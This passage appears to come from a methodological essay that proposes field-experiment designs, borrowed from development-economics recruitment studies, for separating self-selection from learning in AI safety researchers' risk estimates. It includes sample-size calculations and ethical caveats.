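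The method works for risk estimates too. Suppose people about to enter safety research have a median estimate of 20%, and similar candidates who do other work have a median of 10%. Two years later the medians are 25% and 12%. Someone who surveyed only the safety researchers might conclude that the work made them more worried. But on the log-odds scale, the gap between the groups has only grown from 0.81 to 0.89, so about nine tenths of the final gap existed at the start. Most of the rise in the safety researchers' estimates also occurred among the other candidates, and could come from something both groups experienced, such as news about more capable models.

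Bauman and Rose's result for students from other subjects suggests that such a study should include people outside safety research. If people who choose safety research have already read most of the arguments, the work may barely change their estimates, while the same material could have a large effect on an engineer who had never considered the question. Finding that entrants' estimates didn't change therefore wouldn't show that the arguments are weak.

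Donations are also much easier to interpret than stated probabilities. The Zurich students faced the same choice each semester about whether to give away real money, whereas a researcher who answers 20% one year and 25% the next may only be rounding differently. First-year students are also new to academic economics. A study of safety researchers would have to begin well before their first job in the field to observe them that early.

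### An equivalent study for AI safety

A study of AI researchers could combine parts of these designs. It should begin with people who haven't applied for anything, as Deserranno's did in Uganda. Every woman in the recruitment groups answered questions about her work and social preferences before BRAC asked whether she wanted to apply, so the answers also describe the women who didn't apply.

For AI, an independent group could ask several thousand machine learning students and engineers for their risk estimates, long-term concern, skills and best outside offers. Employers must never see the answers, because applicants for safety jobs can guess that a high risk estimate might help them. Some months later, the participants would see an advertisement for a real safety job. Some versions would emphasise the salary and others the purpose of the work. Participants in the same department or company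 would see the same version, because colleagues talk to each other. The Mexican programme similarly offered only one salary in each locality. A separate group would see the same advertisements and say only what they thought the job involved, which would show what people infer about the job from the salary.

If belief has a correlation of 0.24 with the entry index and 1% of the panel applies, applicants' risk estimates would average 0.64 SD above everyone else's. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 20 applicants and therefore a panel of 2,000, about the number of people who replied to the latest AI Impacts survey. Testing whether belief matters when the other traits are held constant would require a larger panel. If the direct effect were half as large, the test would need about 80 applicants and a panel of 8,000.

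The effect of pay on applicants' beliefs would be far harder to measure. In the example with log traits, halving the pay that everyone gives up lowers the average log risk estimate of those willing to enter by only 0.07 SD. Detecting that would take roughly 2,500 applicants for each version of the advertisement, and the total would be more than twice the number who applied to MATS's summer programme. It would be better to start by asking participants what a high salary signals, since all of them can answer, not just those who apply.

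The last stage would separate selection from learning. In Mexico, the programme grouped applicants who had passed a minimum score by advertised pay and test results, then drew names at random within each group. If a safety fellowship did the same for some of its places, those who got in and those who missed out would have started with the same beliefs on average, so any difference a year later would come from the fellowship. This is a better comparison than one between people just above and just below a cut-off, who differ slightly in ability.

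Employers would probably, and understandably, refuse to fill senior positions by lottery. A lottery is more feasible for fellowships that have many more good applicants than places, but it would show only how a few months of training affect people early in their careers.

Such experiments also affect real careers. James Wintrup criticised the Zambian trial in 2021, partly because it could do harm, and Ashraf and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood it. Whoever was right, the original posters advertised a route to higher positions, and by 2019 only five of the 307 health workers had applied for the training those positions required. An AI employer could avoid a similar complaint by varying only which true facts about a job it puts first, and by giving every finalist full details before they resign from another job.
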